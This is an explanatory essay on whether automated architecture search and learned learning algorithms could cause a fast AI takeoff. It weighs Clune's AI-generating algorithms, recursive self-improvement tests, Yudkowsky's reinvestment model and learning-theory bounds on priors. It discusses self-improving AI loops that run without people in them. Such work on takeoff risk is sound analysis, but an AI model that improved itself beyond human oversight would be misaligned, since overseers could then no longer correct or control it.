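# Automated architecture search and learned learning algorithms as a route to fast AI takeoff

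## What is searched for, and what counts as a fast takeoff

Automated architecture search and meta-learning are branches of machine learning in which computers do part of the work of AI researchers. Architecture search looks for better structures for neural networks, the layered mathematical functions behind almost all current AI. Meta-learning uses experience from many tasks to learn new tasks better, and its most ambitious form searches for the learning procedure itself. Neither is new, and *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks* (Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of learning to learn back to 1987.

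Automated architecture search and learned learning algorithms appear in forecasts of AI because they might speed up progress. If machines can search for both the structure of an AI system and the way it learns, one discovery might bring a large gain at once, and the next might follow sooner if no human researcher has to take part. The computer scientist Jeff Clune has proposed a research programme along these lines. Such gains could produce a fast takeoff, meaning a transition from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI in months or less, without years of strong intermediate systems. Whether these searches could cause one depends on what they change and on how "fast" is defined.

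### The parts of a learning system

A small image classifier is enough to show the parts. PyTorch's *Training a Classifier* (2017), a beginners' tutorial for a popular machine-learning library, explains a program that sorts 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck.

The training data are photographs with the right answer attached. The architecture is the fixed structure of the network: which operations it contains and how they connect. Here two convolutional layers pass small filters over the picture, and three further layers combine what the filters pick up into ten scores, one per class. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside those operations, and the layer sizes in the tutorial come to 62,006 of them. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the weights. It takes four photographs at a time, measures how far the ten scores are from the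 right answers, calculates for every weight which direction would shrink the error, and moves each weight a little. (The technical name is stochastic gradient descent with momentum.)

Training sets only the weights. They start out random, and after two passes through the training data the network classifies 54% of 10,000 new photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A person chose everything else, down to the number of filters and the step size of 0.001. Usually, people collect the data and choose the architecture and the learning rule, and the computer sets the weights.

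In some systems, the learning rule is hard to separate from the weights. Hospedales and colleagues describe networks that take a whole set of training examples as input and adapt through their internal activity, without having to change any weights. The term "learning rule" therefore also has to cover procedures that change a system's behaviour without changing its weights.

### Inner loops, outer loops and priors

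One exercise in the tutorial has the reader widen a layer. A reader who then trains the new network and keeps the wider layer only if accuracy rises has run two loops. The inner loop trains one system on a task. The outer loop changes how that training works and keeps the changes that improve results. Architecture search and meta-learning automate the outer loop.

Hospedales and colleagues write this as one optimisation inside another. Let θ stand for the weights and ω for the choices about how to learn. Then:

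- θ\*(ω) is the θ with the lowest error on the training data, given ω.
- ω\* is the ω for which θ\*(ω) has the lowest error on validation data, which are examples that the inner loop never trains on.

When there are many tasks, the outer loop sums the validation errors over all of them. The inner loop cannot change ω. In the simplest version, the outer loop can evaluate a candidate ω only after an inner loop has finished, so every candidate requires a training run. These runs are trivial for the tutorial's network but may be the main obstacle for a large model.

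ω can include the starting weights, the formula that turns errors into weight changes, the measure of error, the order of the data, and the architecture. Because it can include the architecture, Hospedales and colleagues count some architecture search as meta-learning. The takeoff argument is easier to follow if "architecture search" refers only to a search over structures and "meta-learning" only to methods that improve how a system learns.

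The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) divides architecture search into three parts. The search space defines which architectures are possible, the search strategy decides which of them to try, and performance estimation predicts how well a candidate would do on new data. People usually design the search space, and their choices can exclude entire kinds of architecture. For example, a search that can vary only the number and width of a classifier's convolutional layers will never find a network without convolutions.

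A good outer loop in effect finds a better prior, which is what a learner favours before it has seen any data from the task. A prior can sit in the architecture, the learning rule or the starting weights. For example, the classifier's convolutional layers apply the same filters to every small region of the picture, which builds in the assumption that an edge or a patch of fur means the same thing in a corner as in the middle. With this prior, the first layer needs only 456 weights. A layer with the same number of outputs but a separate weight for every pair of input and output would need more than 14 million.

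Gaier and Ha (2019, *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*) tested how much a network's structure can do by itself. They gave every connection in a network the same weight and searched for structures that performed well across six values of that weight. One task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. With a random shared weight, the best structure scored 515 on average, and a conventional hand-designed network scored 7. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the method reached about 92% accuracy without any weight training. The weights still mattered, since the pole-balancing score fell to 57 when each connection got its own random weight. After normal weight training, the two pole-balancing networks scored 932 and 918, so a good structure can greatly reduce how much a system has to learn without much improving its final performance.

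Gaier and Ha point out that ordinary architecture search has a more modest aim than theirs, since it looks for structures that beat human designs after training and relies on the weights to encode the solution. A prior can also be too narrow. Hospedales and colleagues warn of "meta-overfitting", in which an outer loop fits its choices so closely to its training tasks that they don't carry over to other tasks.

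### What counts as fast

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's classic definition of takeoff speed is the time between human-level AI and superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), Bostrom counted minutes to days as fast, months or years as moderate, and decades or centuries as slow. Later writers often call a takeoff of some months fast as well. All these definitions are imprecise because people disagree about when AI has reached human level and how far above it superintelligence begins.

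Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018 that uses neither term. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of a little under 3% a year, compared with about 19% a year for a doubling in four years and 100% for a doubling in one. So even a "slow" takeoff would be far outside modern experience.

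AI Impacts, a research group, checked whether world output had ever failed a scaled version of the test by doubling in *n* years without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years. It found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and the other between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. Records for the earlier period are sparse, so the precedent is weak. Forecasters lean only slightly towards a slow takeoff. In April 2025, the 221 participants in *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, gave the four-year doubling a 57% chance of coming first.

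A weakness of the test is that it measures AI by economic output, which also depends on how quickly people adopt AI. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a fast takeoff, argued that regulation and institutional delay would keep weaker systems from noticeably affecting output. For example, designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would make little difference, in his view, because design is no longer the step that delays vaccines. Output would stay on trend until very strong AI arrived, so the test would indicate a fast takeoff even if the underlying technology had improved gradually.

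Perfectly smooth progress can fail the test even without such delays. A reply to the LessWrong post *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI does the same work as people, so total output is AI output plus human output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to 1, which together with a little ordinary growth had already doubled the total, so takeoff just barely counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling takes the total from 1.5 to 3. The total grew by only about half in the four years before that, so takeoff counts as fast even though AI output grew at a constant rate throughout.

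Steep growth differs from a discontinuity, which is a jump in capability far above what the earlier trend implied. Yudkowsky's example of a discontinuity is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go although, by his count, it added very little to existing AI technology. Steep growth stays on its trend. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the forecaster Tom Davidson in which AI goes from 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100% in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. This growth is very fast but has no jump. The claim that one lucky search could leap past every earlier system is about discontinuity, so it needs different evidence from the claim that each find speeds up the next, which is about steepness.

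When takeoff starts is also a separate question from how fast it goes. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra on Planned Obsolescence, supposes that AI automates all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in 2028. On the fast view, AI then improves AI software so quickly that it becomes vastly superhuman within months. On the slow view, machines must first automate the physical side of making AI as well, and the transformation takes some years. Sceptics expect research to speed up modestly at most. People with any of these views could agree on the 2028 date, though Cotra adds that those who expect a slower takeoff will probably also expect it to start later.

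### Search and recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Architecture search and meta-learning can run for years without leading to recursive self-improvement.

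The robotics paper *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the learner, which acquires a skill, from the learning procedure, which determines what experience to collect, how to judge it and how to update on it. The improver is whatever revises that procedure, whether a person, a fixed rule, a search or a learned component. Ordinary architecture search and meta-learning improve the learner or the procedure, but the process that revises them stays fixed. This is true even of an early architecture search in which a neural network proposes the candidates and learns from their scores, because the rule that trains this network never changes.

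Suppose a team searches a thousand variants of an image classifier once and keeps the best. The winner may be far more accurate than the original, but it only classifies images, so it can't improve the search. A second search would start from the same search program, and any speed-up would have to come from people or faster chips. The same is true if the winner is a general learning rule that needs a tenth of the usual data. That would be an enormous gain, perhaps a discontinuity, but still a single step unless someone used the new rule to build a better search program.

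Suppose the search is for a research agent, an AI system that proposes, codes, runs and judges experiments by itself, and the winning agent designs the next search. This loop alone is weak evidence of a fast takeoff. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a stricter criterion, under which the successor must achieve a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or a greater improvement with the same resources. Reaching a fixed target sooner is not enough, because a better starting point makes 90% accuracy easier to reach but may not make the next gain of the same size any easier.

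Luo and colleagues ask for two comparisons. First, the improver must produce better learning procedures with the knowledge it gained from earlier repairs than without it. Second, it must use that knowledge to revise itself, and the revised version must beat both the previous version and a revision made without the knowledge. A system can keep producing better products without passing either test.

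*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes two recent systems that show why the comparisons are useful. One of them, AIDE², repeatedly rewrites a research agent. The agent improves, but the outer program that rewrites it stays fixed during the main run. The developers also had one of the resulting agents do the rewriting, from the same starting point as the original program. In three runs of 50 steps each, the two rewriters ended at about 0.780 and 0.782, so the test did not show that the better research agent was also better at improving agents.

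MetaRSI-v1, which also updates its improver, did improve more with that update than without it. The second round added 7.2 points rather than 4.9, and five rounds added 26.2 in total rather than 20.7. This is evidence of recursion, though in only one setting and with the resources used for the updates counted separately. The gain per round shrank over time in both versions, so recursion increased the total improvement but did not accelerate it.

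Whether recursion leads to a fast takeoff depends on how the time needed for each round changes. Suppose the first round takes a year and every round brings an equal gain. If each round takes half as long as the one before, all the later rounds take one more year in total. If each takes 50% longer, the first five rounds take about thirteen years. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the outcome as open. Weak improvement loops that include people are arguably already at work, but self-improvement might stall because good feedback cannot grow fast enough, or because the resources needed to sustain it grow explosively.

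## The argument from learned architectures and learning rules to fast takeoff

Several writers have each defended part of the argument that automated search could lead to a fast takeoff. Put together, it has six premises:

1. Learned components replace hand-designed ones once there is enough data and computation.
2. The same will happen to architectures and learning rules.
3. Learners far better than today's are possible.
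4. An automated search can find one.
5. The benefit of the find arrives quickly and extends to many tasks.
6. Without people in the loop, the next improvement comes faster still.

Premises 1 and 2 are mainly reasons to believe premise 4. On their own, they support only an earlier arrival of strong AI, because a learned component can replace a hand-designed one even if it is only 2% better. Someone who accepted premise 4 for another reason, such as AI systems having begun to do good research, would not need premises 1 or 2.

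A fast takeoff of this kind needs premises 3, 4 and 5. If the benefit takes years of engineering to spread, or is limited to tasks like those used in the search, other systems have time to catch up. A discontinuity doesn't need premise 6, because it could come from a single find with people still in the loop. But it needs an assumption that isn't on the list, that the search goes from an ordinary learner to an extraordinary one without first finding anything in between. Steep growth doesn't need any one find to be large, but it does need premise 6, and it needs premise 4 to hold repeatedly as the easy finds run out. Someone who gives premises 3 to 6 a probability of 80% each, assuming in each case that the earlier ones hold, should give all four together a probability of only 41%.

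### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Jeff Clune defended premises 1, 2 and 4 in a 2019 paper on what he calls AI-generating algorithms, or AI-GAs. An AI-GA would learn by itself how to produce general AI, which for Clune roughly means AI at least as smart as people.

Clune contrasts AI-generating algorithms (AI-GAs) with the "manual path", which he thought most of the field was following. There, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time, such as convolutions, memory modules and better optimisers. Someone must then work out which versions of which blocks combine into one thinking machine. Clune compares this second job to the Apollo programme and complains that researchers rarely discuss it. An AI-GA would need building blocks too, but he expects fewer of them, because the search would discover the rest. He also describes a "mimic path", on which neuroscientists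 copy the brain in detail. He considers it unlikely to be the fastest because it reproduces details that an engineer could skip.

The programme has three "pillars": architecture search, the meta-learning of learning algorithms, and the automatic generation of learning environments (the tasks, simulated worlds and training data from which a system learns). Clune called the third pillar the least studied and probably the hardest.

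Clune included environments because ordinary meta-learning still leaves people the large job of choosing the tasks on which the outer loop tests the learning rule, even though they no longer design the rule itself. Scoring candidates directly on general intelligence wouldn't solve this. In an example he takes from the researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, a search that started with bacteria and kept whichever did best on IQ tests would get no signal until it produced something about as intelligent as a child. He therefore prefers an open-ended search, which keeps inventing new challenges and solutions to them without aiming at a fixed target.

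POET, a program that Clune and his colleagues built, does this on a small scale. It begins with an easy obstacle course and a simulated robot that learns to cross it. Once the robot is good enough, the program makes a slightly altered copy of the course and keeps the copy only if it is neither too hard for every robot nor too easy for any of them. The best robot so far then starts training on the new course. POET can also move robots between courses, and a robot from another course often does much better than one that had stopped improving on its own course. But POET could vary only the hills, gaps and stumps, so it could never produce a robot that swims or plays chess.

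In another experiment, Clune's team trained one network to generate training data for another. The student network learned to recognise real handwritten digits four times faster from the generated images than from real examples, although people could not recognise those images as digits. Clune hoped such generators could eventually produce any learning environment, but he warned that such a large space of environments might be too hard to search.

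Clune's main evidence that learned designs will outperform hand-built ones is the history of computer vision. Before 2012, the best systems relied on hand-designed features such as HOG and SIFT, which summarise the directions of edges in a patch of an image. Neural networks that learned their own features then overtook them. Clune expects AI design to follow the same course, with hand-built systems staying ahead in the near to middle term before fully learned ones pass them and rapidly pull far ahead.

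Clune's existence proof is evolution. A simple process of variation and selection produced human intelligence, with no designer who understood what intelligence was. Evolution was very wasteful, but it produced brains that can learn from few examples, so a wasteful outer loop can produce an efficient inner one. This is good evidence that premise 4 is true in principle. It is weak evidence that a search could succeed on a realistic budget, since evolution ran across a whole planet and Clune's programme depends on finding shortcuts. The sample is also biased, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence.

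Clune thought an AI-GA was more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but he acknowledged that he was uncertain and wrote that his overall aim was not to argue that either path was better or faster. The manual path makes better use of limited computation, and he didn't know whether enough computation for an AI-GA would arrive in time. He thought even a 1% to 5% chance of an AI-GA coming first would justify a corresponding share of research funding. He was more confident in the abstract of a 2019 conference talk, *How Meta-Learning Could Help Us Accomplish Our Grandest AI Ambitions*, where he called the approach "an all-in bet on meta-learning" and argued that AI-GAs were the fastest path to truly powerful AI.

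Clune argues that AI-GAs are the fastest path, which does not imply that they would succeed suddenly. He expected many signs of progress before an AI-GA succeeded, and considered a surprise unlikely any time soon. But he thought it possible that someone would combine the right ingredients with enough computation and get a large step-change that nobody had expected.

Yuxi Liu and Rohin Shah put this possibility more starkly in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. In their summary, the giant computation makes "one good random choice" and suddenly outputs a very powerful, sample-efficient learning algorithm. Someone who replied to the newsletter disagreed, expecting the computation to keep producing better learning algorithms, which people would gradually learn to apply. They disagree about the assumption missing from the list above, that a search can skip the intermediate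 learners, and Clune's arguments from vision and evolution don't settle the question.

Shah also doubted that simulated environments could be complex enough, because he thought the complexity of the real world had been crucial to evolution. Another reply called this too pessimistic, arguing that since Minecraft took at most about 25 developers ten years, a competent team with 10 to 100 million dollars could build a sufficiently rich world. A team may be able to build such a world, but the search also has to run learners in it for long enough, and nobody knows how long that is. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses Clune's three pillars and, citing him, describes research on generating environments as very sparse.

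### A large step, or methods that are already near the limit

In 2021, a commenter on the forum LessWrong took the argument further in a discussion of what researchers could do with a trillion times more computing power. The commenter thought meta-learning and architecture search would be a more productive use of the extra computation than training bigger networks, the use most people in such discussions imagine. The commenter also thought these methods could plausibly set off something like recursive self-improvement, and recommended Clune's paper as expressing a similar view.

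The reasoning starts from vision again. Learned features outperform engineered features, so learned learning algorithms will eventually outperform engineered ones, and if the analogy holds, they will do so by a large margin. For an upper limit, the commenter looked to fully automated research. This could easily be faster by many orders of magnitude, if only because people take so long to enter instructions for the next experiment. (How far automation really speeds up research depends on what else slows it down, such as the experiments themselves.)

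The size of the step also depends on how much room for improvement remains. The commenter's offhand estimate was a probability of about 15% that current deep-learning methods are already close to perfect, and the commenter complained that forecasters too often assume this without saying so. According to the commenter, the main evidence for it is that 99% of published improvements make little difference in practice or at scale.

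A forecaster who believes that current learning methods are near the limit has reason to expect general AI sooner but a slower takeoff. General AI might arrive sooner because it would need only more computation and data, not further breakthroughs. Takeoff would be slower because there would be little room for better algorithms to accelerate progress. Suppose the best possible learner needs half as much computation as today's. A perfect search could then double efficiency once, and after that only more chips or data would help. If the best possible learner needs a thousandth as much, there is room for about ten doublings, and how quickly they come matters a great deal.

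The 15% estimate does not imply that premise 3 is 85% likely, because premise 3 requires room for a large gain, and methods can be well short of perfect yet leave room for only a modest one. The evidence about published improvements is also ambiguous. If 99% of them fail at scale, there may be little left to find, or there may be plenty that researchers are bad at finding. The second explanation casts doubt on premise 4 rather than premise 3, unless machines search better than people.

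### Does the history of vision carry over to learning?

Clune and the commenter both rely on the comparison with vision, and the comparison is weaker than it looks.

One difference is that a search over learning rules may get only a single score from an entire training run, whereas a network that learns features gets a correction for every weight from each small batch of photographs. Researchers can get more information by calculating how each small change in the rule would have affected the whole run, but Clune notes that the computation and memory this requires limit how long and difficult the training tasks can be. If each run yields little information, a search may be able to adjust a learning algorithm that people designed but not invent one.

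Another participant in the LessWrong discussion speculated that vastly more computation would remove this obstacle and push meta-learning past a threshold, as happened with deep learning around 2012. Most methods ignore or roughly approximate the computationally demanding terms that describe how the learner's own corrections depend on the rule the outer loop is learning. The evidence for a threshold is thin, since the participant knew of one paper that reported impressive gains from including these terms and a well-known method that apparently gained little from them.

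A search over learning rules also needs different data. Each example is a whole task with a way of scoring it, rather than a labelled photograph as for a feature learner, and varied tasks are much harder to collect than photographs. Too narrow a set of tasks risks meta-overfitting, which would make premise 5 fail even if the search succeeds. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025), which compares several kinds of outer loop, treats generalisation beyond the training tasks as a central concern for this reason. (Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from rewards.) Premise 1's condition, enough data and computation, is therefore much harder to meet for learning rules than it was for vision.

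Learning also took over only part of computer vision. The networks that displaced HOG and SIFT learned their features, but people designed their convolutional layers and the rule that trained them. Learning may take over those parts next, or it may stop where getting feedback takes too much compute. There may also be less to gain from replacing those parts than there was from replacing hand-designed features. Standard learning rules can surely be improved, but they already use calculus to find the direction in which the error falls, whereas HOG and SIFT were guesses about which details of a picture matter.

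Language models provide some evidence for premise 2. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could learn new tasks from a few examples in its input, using a procedure that nobody had designed. In that sense, a learned learning rule has already succeeded. But it was a by-product of training a very large network with a hand-designed architecture and training rule, not the result of an outer-loop search.

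Language models have also changed how researchers search. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) describes a search in which a language model writes new agents as code, and presents this as work on Clune's pillars of architectures and learning algorithms. It also lists projects in which language models write measures of error, reward functions and training environments for robots. *Learning to Continually Learn via Meta-learning Agentic Memory Designs* (2026) extends the approach to how agents store and use what they learn.

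A search like this starts with much of what people have written about machine learning, so it should need far fewer trials than one that starts from random candidates. This makes premise 4 more plausible but the precedents less relevant, because learned visual features took little from HOG and SIFT, and evolution had no designer. A language model may stay closer to ideas people have already had, so the gap between its designs and theirs could be smaller than the one in vision.

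Lehman (2025), commenting on a method for discovering reinforcement-learning rules, thinks meta-learning could in principle take over much of machine-learning research, since its final aim is to have machines find the learning algorithms. So far, most meta-learning has only helped models adapt to new problems that resemble old ones.

### What the argument adds to Good and Yudkowsky

The idea that machines could speed up their own improvement is much older than these searches. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he thought such a machine could design even better ones, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

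In Good's argument, people build the first ultraintelligent machine by the usual mixture of speculation, theory and experiment, and machines take over the design work only afterwards. The argument doesn't assume that learned components replace hand-designed ones. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry and that teaching it would resemble teaching a child. He also thought that if people could build a machine of ordinary human intelligence, it was fairly likely that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

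Automated design starts earlier in the argument from automated search than in Good's argument. A search process doesn't have to be intelligent, as evolution shows, so it can begin long before any machine rivals a human engineer. It might therefore produce the first very strong system, which Good left to people. But Good defined his machine as better than any person at designing machines, and a search doesn't guarantee that ability. It might find a superb learner that still has to be taught machine design, or one that is bad at it.

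Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, questioned Good's "unquestionably". He thinks the outcome depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further improvement an AI gets by putting its gains in intelligence back into making itself more intelligent. To illustrate, he uses the first nuclear reactor, in which each splitting atom released neutrons that could split others. The number that mattered was *k*, the average number of further neutrons that each neutron led to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows exponentially. Yudkowsky stresses that this is only an illustration and that AI need not behave like uranium. He describes three cases:

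- **_k_ below 1.** Most search spaces are exponentially large, so returns might grow only with the logarithm of the work put in. With natural logarithms, 1,000 units of work return about 6.908. Adding that return to the original work raises the next return to only about 6.915, and later rounds add almost nothing. Progress fizzles out.
- **_k_ slightly above 1.** The world economy already reinvests its discoveries and grows roughly exponentially. AI would take over more and more of the work and growth would gradually speed up, without any one system pulling away.
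- **_k_ well above 1.** Human ancestors became much more intelligent without needing exponentially longer periods of evolution for each step, and people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in faster neurons or better brain algorithms. An AI could do the equivalent, so its growth might be far steeper than ours.

The case for a fizzle is a serious objection to premise 4 if the search has to keep succeeding. An architecture search has to explore the kind of enormous space that Yudkowsky describes, and the next gain may take many times more trials than the last. His evidence for explosive growth is suggestive at best, and he calls his summary of human evolution "incredibly oversimplified".

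The time between rounds matters as much as the return from each. In the first reactor, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without those delayed neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. Yudkowsky applies the idea to an AI that can improve its software immediately instead of waiting for new chip factories. A better learning rule could be such an improvement, but if testing it takes a training run of several months, each round will take at least that long.

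Yudkowsky lists better algorithms among the things an AI could invest in, and he admits that nobody has a strong grasp of the space of possible algorithms. Automated search makes part of this uncertainty measurable. Researchers can measure how many training runs a search used, how much better its result was, and how much compute the next gain of the same size required. These measurements can show whether returns are already shrinking in today's searches, though not what a future AI would find.

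Some of the people behind this research now expect the returns to be very good. Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which is valued at more than $4 billion, according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026). In its launch statement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company calls AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms the "fastest path to superintelligence". This goes further than Clune's 2019 paper, in which the outer search could stay as simple as natural selection.

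In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS* (2026), Recursive's chief executive, Richard Socher, says that the company's automated research system can already outperform years of human optimisation, and that as its research loops run autonomously, "that advantage will compound". If the first claim is right, it supports premise 4 for the problems the system worked on. But beating people once is not evidence for the second claim, which is premise 6. Evidence of compounding would have to come from several rounds of research, with each round reducing the time or resources needed to find the next gain of the same size.

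## What a good prior saves, and what finding one costs

The takeoff argument depends on learners far better than today's being possible (premise 3) and on a search being able to find one (premise 4). Much of such a learner's advantage would come from its prior. Learning theory measures the value of a prior in training examples, which makes it possible to calculate how many examples a better prior could save and how many tasks it would take for those savings to offset the search.

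### What a prior is worth in examples

Let *h* stand for a hypothesis, which is one candidate answer to a learning problem, such as a particular rule for telling cats from ships. Before seeing any data, the learner gives each *h* a weight P(*h*), and the weights add up to 1. Bayes' rule gives the weight of *h* after the data *D*:

P(*h* | *D*) = P(*D* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*D*)

P(*D* | *h*) is the probability of the data if *h* is true, and P(*D*) is the average of that probability over all hypotheses. If the labels contain no errors, the probability of any hypothesis that gets an example wrong drops to zero and the others keep their relative weights, so any preference among the remaining hypotheses comes from the prior.

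Suppose a hypothesis is wrong on more than a share ε of new cases. The chance that it nevertheless fits *m* random examples is at most (1 − ε)^*m*, which is no more than e^(−ε*m*). There may be a great many bad hypotheses, so we allow a total failure probability of δ and divide it among them in proportion to their prior weights. A bad *h* stays within its share, δP(*h*), once *m* reaches (1/ε)(ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)). Now let the learner always choose the heaviest hypothesis that fits. The true one fits as well, so the learner's choice weighs at least as much. If the prior gives the target a weight of 2^(−*k*), it follows that

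*m* ≥ (1/ε)(*k* ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

examples are enough for an error of at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

This is an Occam bound. Lecture notes from the University at Buffalo trace the idea to a 1987 paper by Blumer and colleagues, which gave a mathematical justification for preferring short hypotheses that fit the data. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) derives the bound for equally weighted hypotheses. Unequal weights also work, and *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound* (2013) stresses that its version does not assume any relationship between the prior and the data. The guarantee therefore holds even for a badly chosen prior, but it requires more examples.

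The number *k* is the number of bits needed to identify the target, given the prior. If the prior treats all strings of eight-bit characters alike, a program of 125 characters has *k* = 1,000. If the prior is a catalogue of about a million ready-made programs that includes the target, *k* is 20. With ε and δ both at 0.01, the learner needs about 69,800 examples in the first case and about 1,850 in the second, a 38-fold saving. Each bit the prior supplies saves about 69 examples.

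The figure of 38 is a ratio between two guarantees, and real learners may need less data than either. But the gap is at least partly real, not just a result of loose bounds, because a yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. Identifying one of 2^1,000 equally likely targets therefore takes at least 1,000 such examples, while identifying one of 2^20 takes at least 20.

Real data also contain errors, and often no hypothesis fits perfectly. For this case, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives a bound in which the error on new data exceeds the training error by at most √((ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ))/2*m*). Keeping that excess to 0.01 takes about 3.5 million examples at *k* = 1,000 and about 92,000 at *k* = 20. Both numbers are 50 times as large as before, so their ratio is unchanged.

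A good prior can save far more computation than data. A learner that guesses hypotheses at random from its prior needs about 2^*k* guesses to hit the target, which is a million at *k* = 20 and a number with 302 digits at *k* = 1,000. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) notes that even ten-character programs are too numerous to try one by one, since an alphabet of 128 symbols allows about 10^21 of them. Neural networks avoid this search by improving one candidate step by step, but the paper proves that a simplified form of this training needs an enormous number of examples to learn some short rules. So a prior that saves only a modest amount of data may still make an otherwise impossible search easy.

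### Learning the prior from many tasks

People usually supply the prior. The standard theory of how a machine could learn it instead goes back to Jonathan Baxter's work in the 1990s. Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, supposes that a learner faces an "environment", a probability distribution over related tasks, and samples some of them. The learner looks for a set of hypotheses that contains a good solution to every sampled task but is small enough to learn from quickly. In handwriting, for example, straightening rotated characters helps with every character, so a learner could discover that step on some letters and use it on the rest. In one experiment Baxter describes, a similarity measure trained on 400 Japanese characters was used, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

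For a neural network that learns features shared by all its tasks, the number of examples needed per task scales as *a* + *b*/*n*, where *n* is the number of tasks, *a* is the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and *b* measures how many possible feature sets there are. The *b* term is divided by *n* because all the tasks contribute examples for finding the features. The number of tasks needed to be confident that the features will also suit new tasks grows in proportion to *b*.

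Suppose 980 of the 1,000 bits in the worked example are the same for every task in a family and only 20 differ. Then *a* is about 1,850 and *b* about 67,900, ignoring the constants in Baxter's bound. Learning ten tasks together takes about 8,600 examples per task, learning a hundred takes about 2,500, and learning a thousand takes about 1,900.

Statisticians had already been doing something similar, called hierarchical Bayes, which Baxter credits as the earliest approach. It applies Bayes' rule at two levels. Someone who has tossed many coins from one mint learns about each coin and also about how biased the mint's coins tend to be, which provides a prior for the next coin. *Learning Model Bias* (2019) refers to an information-theoretic treatment in which the formula *a* + *b*/*n* holds exactly.

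### What no prior can do

The no-free-lunch theorems, best known from David Wolpert's work in the 1990s, limit how widely a prior can be useful. They show that every learner does equally well on unseen cases when results are averaged over all possible target functions, with equal weight on each. For example, a problem with three yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no answer has eight possible input combinations and 256 possible functions. After a learner has seen the answers for six combinations, four functions still fit, and they cover every combination of answers for the remaining two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets one of the two right on average.

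Almost all of those functions have no pattern, and real tasks are not an even sample of them, so the theorems don't rule out a learner that beats today's on every task anyone cares about. They do imply that its advantage must come from assumptions about those tasks. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a work on the theory of universal prediction, also concludes that every learning method makes restrictive assumptions, which in a Bayesian analysis are found in the prior.

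The weights in the Occam bound add up to 1, so at most 2^20 hypotheses, about a million, can have a weight of 2^(−20) or more. A prior can therefore make a million targets learnable from few examples only by leaving less weight for all the others. Premise 5, that the benefit of a find extends to many tasks, thus depends on how much structure those tasks share.

A prior that is right for the training tasks can also be wrong for later ones, because Baxter's guarantee covers only new tasks from the same environment. If the prior excludes the truth, no amount of data will correct it. Wilson therefore recommends soft preferences over hard restrictions. In one line of work he describes, networks with a soft preference for symmetry often did as well as networks with the exact symmetry built in, and significantly better when the data were only roughly symmetric. A learner can also guard against a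 wrong prior with little extra data. If it mixes an old prior and a new one in equal parts, it loses at most one bit compared with using either alone, or about 69 examples in the worked case. Mixing may still take a lot of computation, since the learner has to search under both priors.

In Baxter's model, the amount of data needed to learn a new task does not fall below *a*, however many tasks an outer loop has seen, because some information exists only in the new task's data. Experience with a thousand hospitals can teach a learner what usually predicts a readmission, but not that one particular hospital has just changed its discharge policy. In the worked example, perfect knowledge of everything the tasks share reduces the data needed 38-fold, and further search for shared structure does not reduce it any more.

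### When the outer loop pays for itself

If the outer loop uses an amount *C* of some resource, such as processor time, and the prior it finds saves *s* of the same resource on each later task, the search breaks even after *C*/*s* tasks. The saving *s* has to be measured against the best alternative, not against starting from nothing.

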